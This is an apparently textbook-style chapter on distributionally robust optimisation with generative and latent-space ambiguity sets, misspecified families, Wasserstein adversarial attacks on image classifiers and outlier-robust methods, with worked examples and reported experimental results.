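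Kρ is an upper bound, and the same latent radius can allow very different changes in the data. Suppose F(z) = z up to z = 1, with slope 10 beyond that, all the training codes are at 0, and the W2 latent radius is 0.5. Moving every code to 0.5 moves the data by 0.5. Moving a sixteenth of the codes to 2 uses the same latent budget but moves those data points to 11, giving a data-space distance of 11/4 = 2.75. The bound Kρ is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

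The robot's true cost comes from a simulator that has no gradient, so Ren and Majumdar train a second network to predict the cost from the latent code. They keep that network's Lipschitz constant near 0.04. By the argument for norm penalties, the worst predicted cost over the latent ball exceeds the nominal one by at most about 0.04ρ, where costs range from 0 to 1. This bound does not cover the true cost, which Ren and Majumdar expect to vary more than the predictions.

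DRAGEN starts at each sampled code and follows the gradient of the predicted cost until the cost has risen by a fifth of the range of predicted costs. It decodes the resulting code into an environment, adds the environment to the training data, retrains the robot and repeats the cycle 30 times. Later searches start from the generated environments, so the data can drift further than a single search would take them. The radius ρ appears in the theory but is never fixed in the experiments.

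In one test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright using images from a camera mounted on it, which faced a picture of a handwritten digit. Training and test digits came from different collections. DRAGEN earned the highest reward on six of seven digits. For the digit 6 it scored 0.842, compared with 0.756 for the best data augmentation and 0.733 without augmentation. Replacing the search for difficult environments with random moves in latent space gave 0.755, so most of the gain came from the search. Raising the target increase in difficulty from a fifth of the range to half cut the reward to 0.514.

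A real robot arm then tried to pick up 40 common objects, using three separately trained controllers per method. DRAGEN's controllers lifted 39, 39 and 38 objects. Those trained on randomly assembled shapes lifted 36 each, and those trained without extra objects lifted 34, 34 and 33.

### An early adversary with adjustable parameters

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) let the adversary adjust the parameters of a language model. They limited the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P_θ‖P̂) from the adversary's distribution P_θ to the nominal distribution P̂, which is the usual direction in robust optimisation.

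Training both players by gradient steps on this objective was unstable. In a small classification problem with two groups, accuracy on the worse group averaged 58 per cent but varied by nine points from run to run. Michel and colleagues therefore fixed the multiplier τ on the divergence. The best unrestricted adversary then weights each example in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), and Michel and colleagues fitted the language model to the training data with those weights. This raised the worse group's accuracy to 64 per cent and cut the variation to about one point. The method is approximate because the fit minimises the divergence in the opposite direction from the one the problem requires.

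The classifier trained only on real examples, each weighted by how much more probable it was under the adversary than under the original language model. Without using any dialect labels, the method raised accuracy on the worst group of tweets in a toxicity dataset from 53 to 69 per cent. Ordinary Kullback–Leibler reweighting reached 54 per cent.

### A limit on the generator's training loss

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, also let the adversary adjust θ, but they limit the loss J(θ) that the generator was trained to minimise. Their method, GAS-DRO, solves

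sup over θ of E_{P_θ}[ℓ(X)], subject to J(θ) ≤ ε.

J measures how well the generator reconstructs data. One version uses a *variational autoencoder*, whose encoder and decoder are both random. Its J is the average of −log p_θ(x|z), where z is a code that the encoder draws for x. The other version uses a *diffusion model*, which starts from pure noise and generates data by removing the noise in many small steps. Its J is a weighted squared error in predicting the noise.

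The limit on J also limits a divergence. By definition,

KL(P̂‖P_θ) = E_P̂[log p̂(X)] − E_P̂[log p_θ(X)].

The first term does not depend on θ. The second, with its minus sign, is the quantity that both kinds of generator reduce during training, by minimising an upper bound on it. That upper bound consists of J, a term R for the mismatch between the encoded or fully noised data and the distribution from which generation starts, and a constant. Hence

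KL(P̂‖P_θ) ≤ J(θ) + R + C,

where R and C do not depend on θ. C includes the negative entropy of P̂, which is infinite for a raw sample. The bound is therefore informative only for a nominal distribution with a density, although the algorithm computes J from the sample.

The divergence here is KL(P̂‖P_θ), from the nominal distribution P̂ to the generator's distribution P_θ. Michel and colleagues limited the reverse divergence, KL(P_θ‖P̂), which is infinite if the adversary puts mass where P̂ has none. KL(P̂‖P_θ) can stay finite in that case, so the adversary can produce new kinds of data.

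No general formula converts between the budget ε and a Wasserstein radius. Let P̂ be N(0, 1), and let the adversary draw from N(t, 1) one time in ten and from P̂ otherwise. The divergence KL(P̂‖P_θ) is at most −log 0.9 = 0.105 for every t, but the W2 distance is about 31 at t = 100 and 316 at t = 1,000. Conversely, shifting N(0, 0.01²) by 0.1 gives a W2 distance of 0.1 and a divergence of 50. A small divergence budget therefore allows distant outliers, and only the generator's structure can rule them out. The scale of ε also depends on the application. Wen and Yang use 0.015 for forecasting with a diffusion model and 65 for images, where a squared reconstruction error replaces J.

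### Searching over the generator's parameters

GAS-DRO handles the limit with a multiplier μ. It maximises E_{P_θ}[ℓ(X)] − μJ(θ) over θ, and then updates the multiplier by the rule that Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, write as

μ ← max{ μ + η(J(θ) − ε), 0 }.

The penalty μ grows while the generator exceeds its budget and shrinks otherwise. In the forecasting experiment the step size η is 0.01, so a loss of 0.035 with a budget of 0.015 raises μ by only 0.0002 per update. Unless there are many updates, the starting value of μ largely determines how strictly the budget is enforced.

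The expected loss depends on θ through the random draws, so the search needs a way to differentiate it. Wen and Yang use the *policy gradient* from reinforcement learning:

∇E_{P_θ}[ℓ(X)] = E_{P_θ}[ℓ(X)·∇log p_θ(X)],

with all gradients in θ. The generator makes outcomes with a high loss more probable, and the loss itself needs no gradient. For N(θ, 1) and the loss x, the formula gives E[X(X − θ)] = 1, which is indeed the rate at which the mean rises with θ. A diffusion model's density for a finished data point is hard to compute, but each denoising step is Gaussian, so the log-probability of the whole path of steps is a sum of squares. GAS-DRO uses that instead.

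For stability, the method draws paths from a reference generator and weights each by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It caps this ratio at 1 + κ so that no single update moves θ too far. The forecasting experiment uses κ = 0.4 and adjusts only the last 15 of 500 denoising steps.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Wen and Yang prove that after n rounds of the inner search, the average shortfall from the true worst case is at most a constant divided by √n. The average excess of J over ε shrinks at the same rate. The proof assumes that θ exactly maximises the penalised objective for the current μ in each round. Gradient steps on a neural network may not find that maximiser, and the experiments train the generator for only ten epochs per search.

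The theorem also applies to a generator picked at random from all n rounds, but the algorithm in *3D-Learning* returns the last one. Some rounds may exceed the limit as long as others stay well below it.

A second theorem shows that if the loss is bounded, Lipschitz and smooth in the model's parameters, training the model approaches a stationary point of the restricted robust loss, up to an error that includes how far the inner search falls short of its optimum. Wen and Yang (2025) acknowledge in a shorter precursor, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, that global optimality usually cannot be guaranteed.

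### Forecasts and handwritten digits

The forecasting task was to predict the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Wen and Yang trained on 438 sequences from a Californian grid in 2023 and 2024, and tested on 14 sets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and Britain. For the image task, they trained a classifier on 4,096 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on eight sets: MNIST and a second collection, USPS, each in its original form and with three kinds of corruption. The table gives the mean squared forecasting error and the classification accuracy.

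| Method | Forecast error, average | Forecast error, worst set | Image accuracy, average | Image accuracy, worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 62.0% | 42.4% |
| Wasserstein | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 67.0% | 46.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 65.3% | 45.4% |
| Diffusion samples, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | – | – |
| Michel and colleagues | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | – | – |
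| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 68.2% | 46.8% |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 71.5% | 50.6% |

GAS-DRO had the lowest forecasting error on all 14 sets. Adding samples from an ordinary diffusion model to the training data achieved about 60 per cent of GAS-DRO's improvement over ordinary training, and the adversary accounts for the rest. When GAS-DRO used a variational autoencoder instead of a diffusion model, its average error was almost the same (0.0168) and training took 494 seconds instead of 1,897. Ordinary training took 143 seconds.

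The image results are harder to interpret. The classifier had a single hidden layer of eight neurons, which explains the low accuracies. GAS-DRO also perturbed the latent codes while training the classifier, so it combined both kinds of adversary, and no test measures their effects separately. Kullback–Leibler training did better than GAS-DRO on uncorrupted MNIST (86.9 against 85.3 per cent), as did DRAGEN on partly covered MNIST images (65.2 against 62.1 per cent).

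*3D-Learning* applies the diffusion version to planning computing capacity for language models. Underestimating demand degrades the service, while overestimating it only costs money, so the loss measures how bad the resulting decision is instead of the forecasting error. Wen and colleagues report better average and worst-case results than with other robust methods or data augmentation.

### Are the generated worst cases realistic?

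Wen and Yang describe the adversary's distributions as both strong and realistic, and suggest that this explains the results. The experiments measure whether training on those distributions lowers the error on shifted data, which training on unrealistic data can also do. When Wen and Yang replaced 30 per cent of each test sequence with a constant, GAS-DRO again had the lowest average error, 0.0174 against 0.0782 for ordinary training. No power grid produces such a sequence, so success on this test is weak evidence that the generated sequences look like real ones.

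Ren and Majumdar judge realism by looking at samples. DRAGEN's altered sixes have a rotated or straightened long stroke, and its altered mugs have smaller openings. Both changes seem believable, but one mug cannot show whether the adversary makes narrow mugs far too common. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* points out that decisions often depend on the tails of a distribution and on how variables move together, which single samples cannot show. The tutorial recommends tuning such generators on measures that include calibration and violations of known constraints. A direct test of realism would compare the adversary's distribution with data from a real shift, such as another year or region.

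### When the reported worst case is too low

A generator can leave out rare cases because its training data contained none. An event that affects one sequence in 500 has a 42 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 438. Suppose the loss is 1,000 in that event and 1 otherwise, so the true expected loss is about 3. If no setting of θ within the budget produces the event, the restricted robust loss is 1, about a third of the true expected loss even without any distribution shift. This gap does not show up in the training loss, because the sample contains no example of the event to reconstruct.

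Cases that appear in the data may still be too rare in the generator's output. Cutting the probability of an event from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises KL(P̂‖P_θ) by only 0.014. An adversary with a perfect search would raise the event's probability again if it were harmful, but a real search may not find it.

An incomplete search causes the same error even when the family contains the right distribution. Suppose the family is N(θ, 1) and a divergence budget of ½ around N(0, 1) allows a shift of up to 1. Failure again means a value of at least 3, so the worst failure probability is 2.3 per cent and the nominal one is 0.135 per cent. A policy-gradient search estimates the gradient of the failure probability only from the failures it samples. A batch of 1,000 draws from N(0, 1) contains no failures about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

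Clipping the probability ratio can also stop the search. With κ = 0.4 and N(0, 1) as the reference, every failing point has reached a ratio of 1.4 once the mean has shifted by 0.114. Shifting the mean further does not increase the objective, so the search stops at a failure probability of 0.20 per cent, less than a tenth of the true worst case. For any nonnegative loss, the clipped objective cannot exceed 1.4 times the reference generator's expected loss. Periodically replacing the reference with the latest generator would let the search continue, but the forecasting experiment takes its reference from the original training data.

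Restarting the search from several points and keeping the highest loss reduces the underestimate. Michel and colleagues did something similar by testing each model against every adversary saved during training, after discarding those that were too far from the data. In a test on film reviews with a misleading cue, choosing when to stop training by this measure gave 31 per cent accuracy on the worst group, whereas choosing by average accuracy gave zero.

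The highest loss found is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as with any search inside a family. For a latent ball, the ordinary robust loss L(r + Kρ) is an upper bound, which the modeller can use if they can compute it and know a Lipschitz constant for the decoder. GAS-DRO has no comparable upper bound, because its budget does not limit how far the data can move.

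## When the truth or the attacker lies outside the family

Restricting the family lowers the robust loss, but this is an improvement only if the excluded distributions cannot occur. Otherwise the modeller is ignoring a risk that still exists. The coverage argument does not rule out this risk, because it holds only if the true distribution belongs to the family. Hardly any real distribution is exactly Gaussian, so modellers need to know how much harm a small departure from the family does.

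### A bound for a slightly wrong family

Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant K and all distances are W1. Suppose also that the true distribution P lies within ρ of the nominal distribution P̂ and within τ of some member Q of the family M.

1. By the triangle inequality, Q is within ρ + τ of P̂, so its expected loss is at most L_M(ρ + τ).
2. Take the cheapest coupling (X, Y) of P with Q. The losses at X and Y differ by at most K‖X − Y‖, so the expected losses under P and Q differ by at most Kτ.

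Together these give

E_P[ℓ(X)] ≤ L_M(ρ + τ) + Kτ.

The radius grows because Q may be further from P̂ than P is, and Kτ bounds how much the expected loss can increase from Q to P. The bound also holds if all distances are W2, since W1 never exceeds W2. K must be finite, so the bound does not apply to failure probabilities, where the loss jumps by 1 at the threshold.

For example, suppose the loss is max(0, x − 1), which has K = 1, the nominal distribution is N(0, 1), the family contains the Gaussians with variance 1, and ρ is 0.5. The nominal expected loss is 0.083. The worst member of the family within the W1 ball is N(0.5, 1), with an expected loss of 0.198. Because the loss is convex, the robust loss over the whole ball is 0.083 + 0.5 = 0.583.

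| Distance τ from the family | L_M(0.5 + τ) | Kτ | Repaired bound | Whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.583 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.583 |
| 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.583 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.3 | 0.607 | 0.583 |

The gain disappears at τ ≈ 0.28. If L_M rises at a roughly constant rate s per unit of radius, and the robust loss over the whole ball rises at rate K, the restriction helps only while

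τ < ρ(K − s)/(K + s).

With s = K/2, the true distribution must lie within ρ/3 of the family. With s = K, the restriction never helps.

Without the repair, the error can be large. Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1) with five per cent of its mass moved 10 units to the right. This distribution is exactly 0.5 from the nominal one, so it is in the ball. Its expected loss is 0.53, so reporting 0.198 would understate the loss by a factor of 2.7. The nearest member of the family is about 0.46 away, which makes the repaired bound 0.84. This bound is valid, but using the whole ball gives a tighter one.

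### Natural shift and attack

When data change naturally, the modeller may know something about how they change, as when a thermometer drifts, a camera lens yellows, or a hospital starts to admit older patients. The distance τ is then a property of this process, and the modeller can estimate it from other years or sites.

An attacker chooses the distribution after seeing the model, and one who can edit the image file need not stay within a family that the modeller finds plausible. If the nominal distribution belongs to M, every distribution in the ball is within ρ of the family, so an attacker who may use the whole ball can make τ as large as ρ. The repaired bound then becomes L_M(2ρ) + Kρ. This is no smaller than the nominal loss plus Kρ, which already bounds the robust loss over the whole ball without using the family.

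Restricting the family of distributions is justified against an attacker if something other than the modeller's assumption enforces the restriction. For example, an attacker who can only hold objects in front of a locked camera cannot set individual pixels. The ambiguity set should then contain the distributions that this attacker can produce, which may differ a lot from the usual data.

### Attacks on and off the data manifold

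Attacks on image classifiers leave the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, moved, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked a network by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then searched the manifold for the image nearest to each attacked one. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved it at nearly a right angle to the manifold, in the directions that a manifold restriction removes. Handwritten characters gave the same result, though the paper estimated their manifold more roughly, from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

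Stutz and colleagues also found damaging changes along the surface, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, though these were harder to find. With more training data, the success rate of these attacks fell along with the ordinary test error, while that of unrestricted attacks barely changed unless the network had adversarial training. So robustness along the surface mostly means generalising well, which is valuable but gives little protection against unrestricted attacks.

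In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers against two kinds of attack. They trained an image generator, StyleGAN, on photographs in ten classes and replaced each photograph with a close match from the generator, so all 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images lay exactly on a known surface. One attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, which could move an image off the surface. The other could change each entry of the generator's latent code by up to 0.02, which kept the image on it. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

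| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Against latent attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Against both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

The network that performs best against latent attacks classifies only one image in 400 correctly under a pixel attack. Its restricted robust loss could be very low, but that would not certify that the network is secure. Training against pixel attacks does not protect well against latent ones either, so defending against an attacker who can use both would require both kinds of training.

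Huang and Ding's training method was meant to keep the adversary on the data manifold, yet their network kept 48.3 per cent accuracy under pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. If the method had kept the adversary on the manifold, the accuracy would probably have been closer to Lin's 0.25 per cent. The datasets and networks differ, but the result fits the earlier argument that the projection hardly restricts the adversary.

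Images can leave the surface in many directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned more than 90 per cent probability to a chosen class, such as cat. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and the adjusted images spread over about 3,060 dimensions, while real images of one class spread over about ten by the same measure. Part of the difference must come from the random starting noise. But across 18 networks, those whose adjusted images spread over fewer dimensions also withstood attacks better, though even the most robust were far from the figure for real images. *GeoDetect* (2026) finds a similar pattern inside a vision-language model, where attacks push an image's internal representation in directions that clean images rarely use.

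The restricted adversary can be the better choice for natural shift. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains a detector of AI-generated images and tests how well it generalises. Training on attacks that pass through a generator's latent space raised the average score from 79.19 to 94.63, while pixel attacks helped much less. This makes sense because the detector has to recognise images that generators produce.

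### Attacks that use the whole Wasserstein ball

Most tests of robust networks use pointwise attacks, which correspond to the W∞ ball. At the same radius, the W2 and W1 balls are larger and allow stronger attacks.

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, He and colleagues point out that even researchers who trained networks with Wasserstein methods had tested them only with pointwise attacks. They attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. With a radius of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66 per cent under AutoAttack and 45.46 per cent under their W2 attack. The W2 attack worked only after they changed the loss it maximises. With the standard losses, accuracy was 61.32 or 79.00 per cent, because the attack wasted budget on images the network already misclassified.

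Two years later, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) used such attacks for training in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for at most 20 epochs. Accuracy under the W2 attack at 8/255 rose for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 points. For a network originally trained with TRADES, it rose from 42.99 to 50.53 per cent. Pointwise accuracy rose by two to three points for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained with extra data. Accuracy on clean images fell for all five, by 1 to 3.6 points.

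*Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger attack. It estimates how far each image must move before the network misclassifies it and prioritises those that need to move least, much as the adversary did with the four-point sample. It can also move only part of an image's probability mass. The table shows accuracy for the network with the best AutoAttack result on each dataset.

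| Dataset and radius | No attack | AutoAttack (pointwise) | W2 ball | W1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 46.46 | 32.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 73.85 | 39.18 | 10.85 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 30.96 | 17.96 |

The images do not have to move very far. On CIFAR-10, the W1 attack makes the network misclassify a further 61 per cent of the probability mass. If only that part moves, an average budget of 8/255 over all the mass lets it move about 13/255 on average.

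Le and colleagues also attacked two of the networks in Bai's fine-tuning experiment. Before fine-tuning, these networks had 53.16 and 52.14 per cent accuracy under Bai's W2 attack, but 39.18 and 36.91 per cent under Le's stronger W2 attack at the same radius. Bai and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions only with their own attack, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is real.

Another approach is to enlarge the ambiguity set. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Wasserstein budget for the attack and a Kullback–Leibler budget for sampling error. Its bound on the loss under attacks of a given size requires training with a slightly larger radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 44.06 per cent under AutoAttack, against 41.62 per cent with standard adversarial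 training.

Stopping standard training earlier might have worked as well as the new method. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the accuracy of the model trained the standard way peaked at 52.91 per cent, then fell to 45.16 per cent by the end of training. With the new method, accuracy peaked at 51.95 per cent and ended at 48.58 per cent.

### When the bound is loose and the ball is not to blame

A reported loss can be high because the bound is loose, even when the ambiguity set is not too large. For neural networks, the exact robust loss over a W1 ball is usually intractable, so certificates use the nominal loss plus Kρ as an upper bound. Le and colleagues give an example in which this bound overstates the increase in loss by a factor of two. The loss is |x| up to |x| = 1 and ½|x| + ½ beyond that, and all the nominal mass is at 2. The steepest slope is 1, so K = 1, but the loss is that steep only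 between −1 and 1. From 2, the adversary can raise the loss only by moving outwards, where the slope is ½.

At ρ = 0.4, the nominal loss is 1.5, the exact robust loss is 1.7 and the certificate gives 1.9. A modeller who restricted the family to lower the certificate would give up protection to correct an overestimate. The dual formula with λ = ½ gives the exact 1.7 and still covers every distribution in the Wasserstein ball.

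The usual way to find K for a network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but this can greatly overestimate K because the steepest directions of successive layers rarely line up. For ReLU networks, Le and colleagues instead take the steepest slope over all the regions in which the network is linear. They also derive a lower bound on the robust loss and give a condition under which it equals the upper bound. They demonstrate this on a network with two inputs and eight hidden units. Large networks have too many regions to check, so the accuracies in the table come from attacks, which give an upper bound on robustness rather than the lower bound a certificate would give.

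Even when the upper and lower bounds match, they can be too pessimistic for images. The lower bound comes from moving a tiny share of the mass a very large distance, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. The ambiguity set is therefore too large, and it is safe to limit the support to valid pixel values because an attacker cannot go outside that range either.

Le and colleagues state a similar lower bound for smooth networks, using the steepest local slope anywhere. The bound cannot hold for every smooth network, because it grows without limit as the radius increases, while a smooth network with bounded outputs has a bounded loss.

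### Contaminated training data

The truth can also lie outside the ambiguity set because the centre is wrong. Suppose the clean distribution is N(0, 1), but a fault has replaced one per cent of the training values with 1,000. The contaminated distribution is at W1 distance 10 from the clean one. A ball of radius 10 would contain the truth, but its robust loss would be too high to be useful.

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) uses the smallest Wasserstein distance that can be reached by altering up to a share ε of the mass of one of the two distributions. With ε = 0.01, the distance in the example falls from 10 to zero. The ambiguity set contains the distributions in a class G of possible clean distributions that are within ρ of the contaminated data under this distance. In the paper's main case, distributions in G have a variance of at most 1 in every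 direction.

The method does not work without G. The distance leaves out one per cent of the adversary's mass, just as it does with the data, so an unrestricted adversary could put that mass anywhere, and a loss such as |x| would have an infinite worst case. If G limits the variance to at most 1, one per cent of the mass can be at most about 10 from the mean, where it adds about 0.1 to the expected loss.

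The guarantee has the same form. Nietert and colleagues compare the chosen model with the best one under the clean distribution. For W1, the difference in expected loss is at most a constant times

K·(ρ + √(dε)),

where d is the dimension of the data and K is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. They also prove that no method can improve on this in general, apart from the constant. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 in one dimension and 1 in 100 dimensions.

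This moment assumption can be wrong, as can any choice of family. Suppose that a real event with a probability of 0.5 per cent produces values of 100. The clean variance is then about 50, so the truth is not in G, and a method that allows for one per cent contamination can treat the event as a fault. Unlike the rare events that a generator omits, this one is in the sample, but the modeller cannot distinguish it from contamination by the values alone and has to find out where those records came from.

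The class G is not convex, because it bounds the variance without fixing the mean. Nietert and colleagues therefore trim extreme values in each coordinate, estimate the mean, and limit the mean squared distance from that estimate. This constraint is convex, and they prove a version of the dual formula for the new set. They also consider moving the centre to the nearest member of G and using an ordinary ball with a larger radius, which resembles the step from ρ to ρ + τ above. The guarantee would be the same, but they know of no efficient way to find that member.

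### Checking a family before relying on it

To estimate τ, the modeller can fit the family to one part of the data and measure the distance from the held-out points to the nearest member. The modeller should then compare this distance with those for samples of the same size simulated from the family. For 1,000 draws from N(0, 1), the W1 distance to N(0, 1) is typically about 0.04, so a held-out distance of 0.12 would suggest a real misfit. Adding 0.04 for sampling error puts τ at no more than roughly 0.16. The repaired bound in the first example is then 0.41, still well below 0.583.

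A small distance does not rule out rare extreme values. If one value in 1,000 is 30 and the rest follow N(0, 1), the distance from N(0, 1) is only 0.03, which is less than the sampling noise. Yet these values raise the expected loss in the example from 0.083 to 0.112.

In high dimensions, sampling noise makes the distance uninformative, so it is better to compare a few summaries, such as the distribution of the model's losses. For a data manifold, the modeller can project held-out clean images onto the estimated surface, as Stutz and colleagues did with attacked images. If the clean images are as far from the surface as attacked images, the estimate of the surface is poor.

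Stress tests should include changes that the family excludes. Lin and colleagues tested their networks on attacks that were not used to train any of them, including artificial fog, snow and JPEG compression. Under fog, the network trained on both pixel and latent attacks was about ten percentage points more accurate than the one trained on pixel attacks alone.

Almost any model looks safe against a weak attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites Croce and Hein's test of 49 published defences with AutoAttack, in which accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

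The modeller should also report the restricted loss, the unrestricted loss and the repaired bound for a plausible τ. In the first example these are 0.198, 0.583 and, for τ = 0.1, 0.330. If the same model has the lowest loss on all three measures, the choice of family does not affect the decision. If the ranking changes, as it did for the losses 1.5x and sin(3x), the decision depends on whether the family is right. Somebody who knows how the data arise or what an attacker could do to them should judge that.
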